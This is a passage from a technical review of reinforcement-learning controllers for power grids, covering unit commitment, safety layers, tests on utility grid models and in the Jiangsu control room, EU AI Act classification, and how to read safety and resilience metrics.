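*Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (Pramita and O'Sullivan, 2026), a larger study, traces a common scheduling error to the way agents explore. It uses a competition task from the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation. The task has 51 thermal generators on a single bus, a 72-hour horizon, and perfect forecasts of demand, wind and solar output.

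On 100 test cases, a mixed-integer solver kept 12.9 generators running on average. PPO and DQN agents trained from scratch kept about twice as many running, and their schedules cost 39% to 64% more. A simple rule that switches on the cheapest generators until capacity reaches a chosen margin above demand cost 1.6% to 7% more than the optimum. When costs included a charge for unmet demand, the rule cost 10% to 24% more than the optimum.

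The agents decide separately for each generator and explore by sometimes choosing at random. If each of 13 needed generators has a 10% chance of switching off, the chance that all of them stay on for the next hour is $0.9^{13}$, or 25%. Unmet demand costs $12,533 per MWh, while a spare generator typically costs $1,000 to $3,000 an hour. At $2,000 an hour, a spare generator pays for itself if it prevents one 100 MWh shortfall about every 600 hours. Extra generators are therefore worth their cost during training, when they protect against the agents' random choices, but become an unnecessary expense once the agents stop exploring.

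To test this explanation, Pramita and O'Sullivan added noise while training a policy that started with few spare generators. Its fleet grew from 15.0 generators without added noise to between 17.0 and 19.1 with it. Agents trained from scratch with PPO also beat the simple rule when both acted with similar noise, so they had learned the noisy problem well.

Noise does not fully explain the large fleets. PPO agents trained without a bonus for randomness ended with little noise but still ran 26 to 27 generators, compared with the 18 to 19 expected if noise were the only cause. DQN also drifted towards larger fleets when it explored very little.

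The best remedy was to imitate the solver's schedules, then train further in small steps with little exploration. This reduced the extra cost to 2.6%, or about 5% with unmet demand included. Imitation alone cost 0.9% less than the optimum, but only because it left 1.4% of demand unserved.

### Why spare capacity is not a reserve guarantee

The 51-generator task has no reserve constraint. Its program requires supply to meet demand, penalises any shortfall, and limits output, ramping and switching. Holding reserve therefore brought no benefit in the program, and the generators running in the solver's solution had a median total capacity of only 1.03 times demand. With a reserve requirement, the optimal fleet would probably be larger and the agents' excess smaller.

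Pramita and O'Sullivan suggest that some of the agents' spare capacity would act as reserve when forecasts are uncertain, but they did not test this. Even if it would, the agents' training does not ensure that there is enough to cover the loss of the largest generator, or that it is available in the hours when a failure would do most harm. The reserve can also be smaller than the spare capacity. In the three-generator example, 80 MW of unused capacity provides only 50 MW of reserve because one generator holds too much of it.

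The tests also show that spare capacity can be in the wrong place or available at the wrong time. One group of PPO agents ran about 26 generators, twice the optimal number, and still left at least 1 MWh of demand unserved in 29% of cases. The best fine-tuned policies had running capacity of about 1.16 times demand but fell short in 22% to 29% of cases, mainly because they switched generators on at the wrong times. These shortfalls occurred even with perfect forecasts and no generator failures.

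Spare capacity that arises by accident can also disappear when training improves. Less exploration made the policies cheaper because they no longer needed to schedule extra generators as backup. A designer who wants reserve has to specify it, either as a penalty in training or as a constraint on the schedule.

### Policies that guide an exact solver

A policy can save computing time even when a solver produces the final schedule. Pramita and O'Sullivan used their fine-tuned policy to identify generators that it assigned a very high probability of being off in a given hour. They fixed those generators as off and used the mixed-integer solver for the remaining decisions.

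| Policy and confidence threshold | Decisions fixed | Speed-up | Average extra cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 0.1% | 59% | 3.8 times | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| Fine-tuned, 2% | 64% | 6.6 times | 0.19% | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuned, 5% | 66% | 8.5 times | 0.25% | 5.5% |
| Imitation only, 0.1% | 61% | 5.7 times | 0.23% | 27.9% |
| Imitation only, 2% | 69% | 17 times | 4.5% | 78% |

The method fixes a generator as off if its probability of running is at or below the threshold. Extra cost is relative to the best solution found. The imitation-only policy gave larger speed-ups than the fine-tuned policy, but its mistakes were much more expensive. Even when it had to fix only as many decisions as the fine-tuned policy did at the 2% threshold, its average extra cost was three times as high. Fine-tuning seems to have made the policy's confidence more reliable.

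A policy trained from scratch did not help here because it was confident about only 5% of decisions, and fixing those slowed the solver. Giving the solver a schedule as a starting point, without fixing any decisions, saved little time but improved the result. Without a starting point, the solver reached its 100-second limit in 42% of cases and averaged 2.4% above the best solution. With the fine-tuned policy's schedule, the average was 0.07%.

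The solver still enforces the limits in its program, so this is an optimisation-based constraint, even though a learned policy simplifies the problem first. The solver would also enforce a reserve requirement if the program included one, but the program would have no solution if the policy had fixed too many generators as off. In the benchmark, unmet demand acts as a slack variable, so a bad choice by the policy raises the cost of the schedule rather than leaving the program without a solution.

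According to Pramita and O'Sullivan, two supervised methods on the same benchmark also rely on a solver. Za'ter and colleagues' network produced feasible schedules in 31.6% of cases before repair. After a repair step and a solver run that started from the repaired schedule, all the schedules were feasible, and their median cost was 0.07% above the benchmark solution. The competition's winning method, by Fritz and colleagues, held its confident predictions fixed and was on average 20.8 times as fast as the full solve, with a 0.48% cost gap. This speed-up is not directly comparable with those in the table, because the method solved the full system, including hydropower and storage, with a different solver.

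### Evidence from multi-energy systems and buildings

Supply balance is also a constraint in multi-energy systems, which combine electricity and heat from equipment such as heat pumps, boilers and batteries. *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* (Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues, 2023) simulates such a system with a projection layer, which replaces an infeasible action with the nearest feasible one. At the start of training, an agent with this layer achieved 86.1% of the performance of an agent without constraints. Switching to a simple fallback rule whenever the correction was large raised this to 92.4%, because the nearest feasible action can still be poor.

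After training, the layer reached 103.4% of the unconstrained agent's performance, so hard constraints need not make a policy worse. A version that had the fallback rule and also used data to improve its constraint equations reached 104.9%. The comparison doesn't include a carefully tuned penalty. A balance constraint requires accurate figures for every energy input and output, including efficiencies that change as equipment ages.

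Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) compared penalties and constraints more directly in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, using simulated buildings where heating and cooling had to keep temperatures within a comfort band. They first used an optimiser that treated the band either as a hard limit or as a linear penalty, with everything else the same. The two gave nearly identical results once the penalty weight exceeded the limit's Lagrange multiplier, or shadow price, as the exact-penalty theorem predicts.

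However, the shadow price varied between buildings. The penalty weight that did best on the 30 training scenarios scored 3.9% worse than the hard limit on 48 new buildings. A weight about a third as large scored 7.5% worse in training and 379% worse on the new buildings. A penalty weight tuned on one feeder or generator fleet could fail on another for the same reason.

They also trained PPO policies with a fixed penalty, an adaptive Lagrange multiplier or a projection layer. The projected policy kept temperatures within the band from the start and performed best early in training. With longer training, it got worse and the Lagrangian policy overtook it. The fixed-penalty policy never learned to meet the requirement, although its comfort weight was about four times the estimated shadow price and a weight well above that price had been enough for the optimiser.

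## Tests on utilities' own grid models and in real operation

Most of the experiments so far ran on public test grids. Tests on a utility's own network data are closer to real operation, although the loads and sensor readings are often still synthetic. Laboratory tests with real inverters are closer still, followed by software that advises operators, and then by controllers that act on the grid without approval. Researchers have published less data from tests that are closer to a live grid.

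### A German low-voltage grid with few sensors

In *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Curative Curtailment with Partial Measurement Availability* (2024), Wolf, Böttcher and colleagues trained a controller on the layout of a real low-voltage grid run by the German utility Schleswig-Holstein Netz. The controller could measure only 7% of the buses, and could curtail (reduce) generation or demand and set reactive power only at those buses. The load and solar data were synthetic.

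The constraint was soft, implemented as a reward penalty on the worst voltage and line violations anywhere in the simulated grid, including at buses the controller could not measure.

Of 20,453 quarter-hour cases, 7,041 had a violation, and the controller solved 99.7% of these. The paper reports that 22 cases remained, all overloads, but also that the controller solved 98.8% of overloads, which would leave about 79. The test was fairly easy, because the training cases were altered versions of the test cases.

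Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues published a follow-up with stricter tests, *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, in July 2026. They simulated a year of future operation with more solar panels, electric cars and heat pumps, and kept 20% of the cases for testing. The controller could measure and adjust 10% of the buses, and could curtail active power but not set reactive power. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, first estimates from the measurements whether the grid has a violation. If it detects one, a policy network curtails power in several steps, with new measurements after each.

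With accurate data, this controller reduced the total size of violations by 98.9%. Violations remained in 60 of 726 cases (8%), mostly close to the limit. The controller curtailed less than twice as much power as an OPF solver with complete information.

A slightly modified version of the 2024 controller, without the classifier, left 176 of the 726 cases unsolved, a success rate of 76% compared with 99.7% in the earlier study. Shorter training may explain part of the drop, since the 2024 controller trained for 1.2 million steps and this version for 200,000. The new two-part controller trained for 500,000 steps, although the paper describes the comparison as having equal training.

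### Sensor noise and wrong line data

Hoppe and colleagues then added random errors to the measurements, scaled to the manufacturer's stated uncertainty for the sensors. The controller still reduced total violation by 98.8%. The classifier missed 15 violations instead of 4 and raised 49 false alarms instead of 7. The errors averaged zero, so the test does not cover a sensor that always reads too low or stops reporting.

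Wrong line data did much more harm. The researchers multiplied each line's resistance, reactance and capacitance by a random factor with a standard deviation of 5%. They trained a new controller on this altered grid and tested it on the original. Total violation fell by only 79.6%, and 301 of the 726 cases still had violations.

The altered grid had higher minimum voltages than the original, so the policy learned to curtail too little. The classifier also missed 119 violations, and in those cases the controller did nothing.

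The size of this drop is uncertain. The study appears to use a single randomly altered grid, and another random draw could have produced lower voltages and an overcautious controller, with fewer violations and more curtailment. The two controllers also differed in more than their line data. Each was the best of a set of training runs on its own grid, and the one trained on wrong data had a different neural network and a penalty weight less than half as large.

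Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The controller with wrong line data and the one without a classifier have the same average violation, but the stated reductions are 79.6% and 90.9%. The averages imply a reduction of about 85% for both. The classifier's error rates imply roughly 1,300 test cases with violations, rather than the 726 reported.

Real line data could be worse than the test assumed. Independent errors partly cancel along a path, so if 16 similar lines in series each have a 5% error, the error in their total resistance is only about 1.25%. But if a utility's records list the wrong cable type for a whole street, the errors all have the same sign and don't cancel.

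The study doesn't show whether soft or optimisation-based constraints handle such errors better, because it didn't test an optimisation layer with them. The OPF solver used for comparison had complete measurements and the correct line data. A projection layer would have had to use the same wrong data and also estimate the voltages at the 90% of buses without sensors. A margin against model error might have protected it, but with more curtailment.

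Optimisation can also rely less on the grid model by using measurements as feedback. Zhan, Morren and colleagues (2025) study such a controller in *Robustness Assessment of Primal-dual Gradient Projection-based Online Feedback Optimization*. It needs neither an accurate grid model nor data on the loads it can't control.

The one-bus feeder is a simple example of this principle. Suppose the true $X$ is 0.036 and the controller assumes 0.04. Its first setting, $q=-0.5$, leaves the voltage at 1.052. The controller measures the remaining excess of 0.002, corrects it using the same wrong value of $X$, and moves to $q=-0.55$. The voltage is then 1.0502, and each further step removes 90% of the remaining excess.

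Feedback does not prevent the initial violation, and it can correct only measured voltages. Hoppe and colleagues' policy also receives new measurements after each step, but from only a tenth of the buses. A fair comparison would give a penalty-trained policy, a projection layer with a margin and a feedback optimiser the same sensors and the same incorrect line data.

### A transmission operator's full model

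Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, worked with staff of ISO New England, which operates the transmission grid in the north-eastern United States. They used the operator's own grid model, which has about 21,000 buses and 19,000 circuit breakers. They merged buses connected only by breakers, which reduced the model to about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches. Despite the paper's title, all the results come from offline simulation.

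On this model, the researchers trained a SAC agent with 20 selected outages of one or two components, then tested it on ten new outages in 5,000 scenarios. They report that it corrected the voltages in one step every time, but they give the results as rewards, not as voltages or violation rates. In some scenarios, the outage removed the violation before the agent acted, and they do not report how many.

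The tests with wrong line data used only the 14-bus and 200-bus test grids. The researchers trained agents on grids with an impedance error of 8% or 20% on one line, or random errors of up to 20% on every line, and tested them on the correct grid. The DDPG agents still corrected nearly all voltages in one step. When the reward also included line losses, the errors increased losses but hardly affected voltage control.

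This seems to contradict the German result, where smaller errors did more damage, but differences between the tasks could explain it. Shi and colleagues' agents adjust generators' voltage set-points, which act on voltage directly, and in the basic test they had no reason to stay near a limit. Hoppe and colleagues' policy earned more reward the less it curtailed, which pushed it towards the voltage limit, where a small error causes a violation. Controllers trained by imitation failed for the same reason in experiments by Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues.

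The German study improves on the New England one by reporting violations and by putting the errors into the utility's own network model. But its low-voltage grid is much simpler than a regional transmission network, and nobody appears to have repeated the mismatch test on a transmission operator's full model.

Similar work has used data from Chinese utilities. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained five agents on 120,000 snapshots of the East China grid, and all made decisions in less than 20 milliseconds. Shang, Yang and colleagues (2021), a team that included staff from utilities in Zhejiang province, trained agents to adjust line flows in scenarios for planning future operation. Planning is less risky than live control because engineers can check a scenario long before anyone acts on it.

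### Real equipment in the laboratory

In a power-flow simulation, inverters usually carry out each command immediately. On the one-bus feeder, a solar injection of 0.6 with no reactive power puts the voltage at the 1.05 limit. If injection then jumps to 1.0, the voltage is 1.07 until the controller's next setting takes effect. The length of the violation depends on measurement, communication and inverter delays, which a better policy or projection does not remove.

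Power-hardware-in-the-loop tests include such delays. *OptiQU* (2026), a project on voltage and reactive power control, describes a laboratory set-up with real solar inverters, charging stations and batteries. A real-time simulator represents the rest of the grid and exchanges power with the equipment through an amplifier. The set-up also emulates the communication channels that carry measurements and set-points. The project's engineers first check that the laboratory reproduces field conditions, then test every control method there before deploying it.

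This procedure would suit a learned controller well, because the equipment can expose errors without putting customers at risk. Hoppe and colleagues list hardware-in-the-loop and field tests as next steps for their controller.

### Grid Mind, from a 14-bus test to a control room

The best-documented attempt to bring a learned controller into a control room is Grid Mind, a project of the research institute GEIRI North America with funding from State Grid Corporation of China. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a DQN agent trained to choose voltage set-points for the five generators on a 14-bus test grid. After a few hundred training cases, the agent corrected most voltage problems in fewer than two steps, even with a line out of service. In the proposed design, operators verify each action before carrying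 it out.

The agent had only 120 actions, the possible ways of assigning five fixed set-points to the five generators, according to the presentation slides *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019). One generator was therefore always at 0.95 p.u. and another at 1.05 p.u., and the agent could never set all five to 1.00 p.u.

The slides describe Grid Mind as a future assistant to operators and, in the long term, the core of a robot that runs the power system. The evidence at that point came from simulations of 14-bus and 200-bus systems. The team deferred cases with little spare reactive power to future work, although voltage limits are hardest to meet in those cases.

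In November 2019, Diao, Shi and colleagues installed a SAC agent in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company, as they report in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (2020). Every five minutes, the agent received the state of the grid around the city of Zhangjiagang, a network of 45 substations, 12 generators and about 100 lines. It then computed generator voltage set-points to reduce line losses while keeping voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 p.u. and flows within ratings.

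The team collected 7,249 snapshots between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020. Voltages were outside their limits in 1,019 of them. The agent's settings removed the violations in 1,014 cases and reduced them in the other five. Line losses fell by 3.6% on average.

These figures come from real grid states, but the improvements were apparently calculated rather than measured. The paper describes its evidence as numerical simulations in a real-time operating environment. It reports no voltages measured after an operator applied the agent's settings, and does not say how often operators applied them. About 40% of the period's roughly 12,000 five-minute intervals are also missing from the data, and the paper does not explain why.

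The training and test sets also overlap. The team added two more copies of the data, shuffled everything and set aside 20% for testing. If each snapshot appeared three times, about 96% of the test cases had at least one copy in the training set ($1-0.2^2$). The separate real-time figures may not be affected, but the paper doesn't make clear which snapshots each model was trained on.

A soft constraint can be very weak, even in software installed at a utility. Under the reward formula as printed, the penalty for a single bus at 1.08 p.u. is about 0.00001 points, while the penalty for an action that removes the violation but raises losses is at least 1 point. If no setting could both meet the limit and reduce losses, the agent would score better by leaving the voltage too high. Its high success rate suggests that the two aims rarely conflicted that winter.

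The team updated the agent twice a week to keep up with changes in the grid, so engineers would have to repeat any verification of the neural network just as often.

### The missing closed-loop evidence

The 2020 paper mentions a pilot, already under way, in which an agent's commands would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone without an operator in between. The team does not appear to have published violation data from this pilot. As of late 2026, no published closed-loop test on a utility's live grid seems to report violations for any reinforcement-learning controller, whether its constraints are soft or optimisation-based.

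Useful data would include the voltages measured before and after each action, how often an operator or safety layer intervened, and the existing controller's results under similar conditions. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of steps break a limit takes about 3,000 independent steps without a violation. At five-minute intervals, 3,000 steps take ten and a half days, but consecutive steps are not independent because they share the same weather and demand. A real test would therefore have to run much longer and cover several seasons.

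Reports of funding for AI grid tools are easier to find than measurements of their performance. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. The announcement shows interest in such tools, but not how well they keep a grid within its limits.

### What grid operators ask for

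Grid operators mostly describe AI as a source of advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as a way to give control-room staff recommendations to speed up their decisions. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, is similarly cautious. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five needs a company must meet to deploy AI and keep it working, and warns that the benefits will take time.

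Utilities also need to explain an action afterwards. Utility Dive's October newsletter, *Google supersizes PJM VPP* (2026), reports that AI outputs nobody can audit are limiting wider use of AI. It quotes one expert as saying that most utilities could not reconstruct "what an AI system read, what it did and why".

Optimisation-based constraints make it easier to check a controller's actions afterwards. A projection layer can record the action the policy proposed, the voltages the model predicted, the limit that forced a correction and the action sent to the equipment. Engineers can later check each of these against the measurements. A network with only soft constraints can have its inputs and outputs recorded, but these don't give engineers a reason for the action that they could check in the same way.

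The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory reliability standards in North America. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC has released a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, which offers guidance but does not bind utilities. The existing standards apply whatever software a utility uses. Diao, Wang and colleagues note that these standards require a grid to withstand the loss of any single component. A learned controller would therefore have to work after such a loss as well as in normal operation.

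### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it to be a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep event logs, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The Act does not set a maximum rate of constraint violations for a grid controller.

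These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

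The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or user assistance does not qualify.

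The same network could therefore be classified differently depending on the purpose it is sold for. A controller sold only to reduce line losses looks like performance optimisation, even if a bad setting could push voltages too high. One sold to prevent overvoltages that damage equipment looks more like a safety component. An agent like the one in Jiangsu does both, so it would not be solely for optimisation, and its status would depend on whether correcting voltages counts as protecting people or property.

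The European Commission's draft guidelines leave open whether a controller that sets voltages or switches lines by itself is high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists many examples for electricity, but no such controller. Demand forecasts and outage warnings are not high-risk in these examples. One reason given for the warnings is that a false alarm doesn't cause an outage, since the operator still decides what to do. That reasoning would not cover a closed-loop controller, whose mistakes affect the equipment directly.

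Human involvement does not always determine whether a system is high-risk. The European Commission's page classes a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as load distribution, stability or shutdown. It classes another system, which detects anomalies for a human operator to check, as not high-risk. The Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and may be revised, so a developer planning a closed-loop test cannot yet rely on them to classify a system.

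## What multi-metric evaluation shows about safety and resilience

The case for a learned controller depends on simulation scores because there is no published violation data from live grids. Most studies report several scores, and a controller can improve on one while getting worse on another.

### What the common metrics measure

| Metric | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | How long the simulated grid keeps running | Violations that don't end the episode |
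| Violation rate | Share of steps with a broken limit | Size and duration of each violation |
| Violation size | Distance beyond the limit, as a maximum or a total | How often limits break, if only the maximum is given |
| Peak loading | Highest line loading in an episode | How long it lasted and how many lines it affected |
| Safety margin | One minus the highest line loading | Voltage and reserve |
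| Composite safety cost | Weighted sum of several violation rates | Which limit improved and which got worse |
| Interventions | How often a shield or projection changes an action | Whether the change helped |
| Operating cost | Fuel, losses, redispatch or curtailment | Savings made by breaking limits |
| Recovery time | Time until performance returns to a chosen level | Depth of the loss, and later relapses |
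| Load served | Share of demand supplied | Repeated disconnection of the same customers |

Researchers measure survival as the share of test episodes that a controller completes or as the share of all available steps for which the grid keeps running. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026) reports both. A controller that collapses five hours before the end of every week-long episode would score 0% on completed episodes and 97% on steps.

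Violation rate and size can rank two controllers in opposite orders. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the leading entries in the 2026 AI4RealNet challenge, a contest on a simulated 118-bus grid. Under the challenge's rules, a line trips if it stays overloaded for more than three five-minute steps, or at once if its loading exceeds 2. Suppose one controller leaves a line at a loading of 1.02 for four steps in a row, and another leaves it at 1.40 for two. The first controller has twice the violation rate but a tenth of the total excess. Only the first controller loses the line, which neither metric shows but the length of the longest overload would.

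The size of violations also matters when judging a policy without its safety layer. When Yun and colleagues switched off the projection in their quadrotor policy, no episode was safe, but the violations were small and spread over many steps. Under a pass-or-fail score, these episodes would count the same as crashes.

The number of interventions grows with episode length, so a rate per step is easier to compare. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses standard test tasks outside power systems, reports the share of steps in which the filter noticeably changes the action, the share in which the filter needs slack, and the smallest safety margin in each episode. Together these figures show whether a low violation rate comes from the policy or from constant correction by the filter.

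### When a composite score improves and a limit gets worse

The evaluation score in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* weights overloads at 0.9 and voltage violations at 0.1, so one step with an overload counts as much as nine with a voltage violation.

On the 36-bus grid, physics-guided RL overloaded lines less often than ACE, but its voltage violation rate was 62% higher. The safety cost formula still gives it a 46% lower cost than ACE (0.80 compared with 1.49). The scores printed in the study, 0.52 and 1.40, imply a larger reduction of 63%.

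The ranking depends on the weights. With the reversed weights that the study uses in training, physics-guided RL scores 3.63 and ACE 2.35. Physics-guided RL is safer by this kind of score only if overloads get more than about 62% of the weight. The simulation does not determine the right weight, which depends on how serious an overload and an abnormal voltage would be on a particular grid.

Contest scores have the same weakness. The AI4RealNet score weights operation at 80% and renewable energy use at 20%. The controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues completed 184 of 208 scenarios in validation and 189 of 208 in the final test, yet its score fell from 72.9 to 64.4. The two phases used different scenarios, and the team has not yet found the cause of the drop.

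### Reading the tables of a shield study

Gitesh Malik's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* is a good paper for practising how to read such results. Malik tests a PPO policy with and without a one-step shield. The full method combines the shield with a hierarchical policy, in which a high-level network proposes changes to the grid's layout and a lower layer carries them out. Episodes last at most 200 steps, or about 17 hours at five minutes a step. In the table, peak loading is the highest loading in each episode, averaged over episodes, and a veto is an action the shield rejects.

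| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus grid with a line outage | PPO | 50 | 1.21 | no shield |
| | PPO with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Full method | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | PPO | 200 | 0.88 | no shield |
| | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchical policy only | 200 | 0.98 | no shield |
| | Full method | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

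The shield is meant to enforce a hard limit of 1, but with the PPO policy the peak after an outage averaged 1.14. According to the paper's appendix, the controller can only do nothing or open a single line, and the shield replaces every rejected action with doing nothing, which may explain why the peak exceeded the limit.

Doing nothing can't clear an overload that already exists, unless demand or generation happens to change, and opening a line can make it worse. In the earlier example of two parallel lines, the shield would reject opening either one, and the overload of 1.11 would remain. (The main text describes a different shield, which searches for the nearest safe alternative, so it is unclear which version produced the results.)

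The outages alone may not have caused most of the overloads. Malik reports that all controllers faced identical conditions, with the outage at the start of the episode, but the full method's average peak was only 0.85. This suggests that most of the outages didn't overload a line by themselves. The PPO policy may have opened more lines one at a time, passing the one-step check each time, until demand rose and overloaded the remaining lines. If the appendix describes the available actions correctly, the policy couldn't close those lines again.

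This would also mean that the best policy on the 14-bus grid mostly leaves the network alone. A comparison with a do-nothing controller would have tested this, but the tables don't include one.

On the large grid, every version survived all 200 steps, so survival does not distinguish them. PPO without a shield had an average peak loading of 0.88, and the full method had 0.87. Malik gives no spread for these averages, and under the paper's general rule they cover only five episodes. The paper's two tables for the large grid also give different veto counts for the full method, 10.0 and 12.4. The 0.01 difference in peak loading is therefore no evidence that the full method is better. The unshielded versions had zero vetoes because they had no shield to reject anything, so that count does not show that their proposals were safe.

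The paper wrongly lists 59 lines for its large, 118-bus grid. A connected network of 118 buses needs at least 117, and 59 is the line count of the 36-bus grid. The text also still contains a drafting note about inserting the figures.

The rise from 50 to 158 steps is large enough to suggest that a shield helps a weak policy after an outage. The large-grid test does not support Malik's claim that reliable control requires both the hierarchy and the shield.

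### How much a clean test proves

If a controller's true violation rate is $p$, the chance of no violation in $n$ independent steps is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Malik's outage test had 20 episodes of 200 steps each, or 4,000 steps in total. Even if the full method had broken no limit in any of them, its true violation rate could still be 0.075%, or about 79 five-minute steps a year. All 20 episodes ran to the end, but the true collapse rate could still be almost 14%.

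Consecutive steps aren't independent, so the bound for steps is too optimistic. If the correlation between neighbouring steps is $r$ and fades geometrically with distance, $n$ steps are equivalent to roughly $n(1-r)/(1+r)$ independent ones when estimating an average. With $r=0.95$, the 4,000 steps are equivalent to about 100, and the bound rises to about 3%. Treating each episode as one observation is simpler and safer, provided the episodes cover different weather and demand.

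When episodes are long, a test can include many steps but few episodes. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) reserves five unseen weeks for testing, or about 10,000 steps. A policy that survives all five weeks could still collapse in up to 45% of weeks.

The same algorithm can also produce a good policy in one training run and a poor one in the next, so Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer train each version of their agent five times and report the mean and spread. For one version, however, they average only the three successful runs. If the agent survived 90% of steps in each successful run and none in the failed runs, leaving out the two failures would raise the average from 54% to 90%. A utility that trains a controller only once needs to know how likely training is to fail.

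Two controllers should be compared on the same scenarios, because this removes much of the random variation. Krame Kadurha and colleagues do this with 764 week-long scenarios. Their controller uses convex optimisation and approximate power-flow formulas to propose actions, simulates each proposal two steps ahead, and picks the best. It has no learned decision rule.

The full controller completed the week in 706 scenarios, and a version without one of its optimisation programs did so in 682. Both versions completed the week or both failed in 702 scenarios, which therefore don't help distinguish them. Of the other 62, the full controller alone completed 43 and the reduced version alone completed 19. If the program made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur with a probability of 0.003. Comparing the two totals as if they came from separate scenarios gives weaker evidence, with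 a probability of about 0.03.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested nine parts of the controller in this way, and six passed the usual 5% significance threshold. If none of the parts had any effect, nine independent tests would still produce at least one such result 37% of the time. Three of the six parts still pass when the threshold is divided by nine to correct for this.

### Rare events and worst cases

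Simulating random days is an inefficient way to study rare failures. If one day in 1,000 is severe, with several lines out at once, 10,000 random days would include only about ten severe ones. A researcher can instead simulate 1,000 severe and 1,000 ordinary days and weight the results by how common each kind is. If the controller fails on 50 of the severe days and none of the ordinary ones, its estimated failure rate is $0.001\times0.05$, or one day in 20,000.

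The estimate is only as accurate as the assumed frequency of severe days. It is also very uncertain, because 1,000 ordinary days without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate of 0.3% on ordinary days. An evaluation that concentrates on severe days therefore still needs many ordinary ones.

Another approach is to use an optimiser or a second learning agent to search for the conditions that harm the controller most. This can find a weakness that random tests would miss, but it doesn't show how often the weakness would matter. A search that finds no weakness is also weaker evidence of safety than a worst-case proof.

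### Robustness and resilience

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) defines both terms for agents that relieve overloaded lines. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance under a disturbance, and resilience is the ability to prepare for one, adapt to it and recover quickly.

Robustness and fast recovery do not always occur together. Suppose that after a storm, one controller keeps supplying 90% of demand but takes ten hours to restore the rest, while another drops to 40% but restores full supply after one hour. The first is more robust, but its slower recovery leaves more demand unserved in total, equal to one hour of full demand compared with 0.6 hours for the second.

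Tjhay and colleagues tested a trained agent on a 14-bus grid over 35 episodes of up to four weeks. They disturbed the agent's measurements but not the grid itself. With random errors or small deliberate distortions, total reward and survival mostly stayed above 90% of normal. Both fell below 30% with an attacker that had learned when and how to interfere, a weakness that a test with random errors alone would have missed.

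Other metrics show problems that survival does not measure. Under random errors, the agent took many more actions to earn a similar reward, which matters if switching wears out equipment.

Resilience is measured by comparing rewards with and without the disturbance. Degradation time runs from the start of the disturbance to the lowest reward, and restoration time runs from there to the highest reward that follows. Using the highest reward as the endpoint can exaggerate the restoration time. If performance returns to normal after two steps but the highest reward comes 400 steps later, the measured restoration time is about 400 steps.

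Early collapse distorts these metrics in the opposite direction. The learned attacker looks like the mildest disturbance by three of the reward-based measures, with the fewest degradations per 1,000 steps, the shortest degradation time and the smallest drop in reward. This is probably because the grid often collapsed early, which left little time to record a long decline. A collapsed grid should count as serving no load until the planned end of the episode.

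A second set of measures compares the grid's state with its state in an undisturbed run. The learned attacker does stand out on these measures, with restoration taking 1,057 steps on average, compared with 288 to 452 for the other disturbances. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which depends on the relative sizes of the measurements, not their overall scale. The similarity would be 1 even if every value were double that in the undisturbed run, so it can't replace a check of the limits.

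*Dynamic Resilience Assessment of Power Systems With Data Center Load Events* (2026) measures the disturbance, the degraded period and the restoration separately, which shows the phase where the loss occurs. It then combines the three values into a weighted sum, so readers need the separate values as well as the total.

### Tests with outages and attacks

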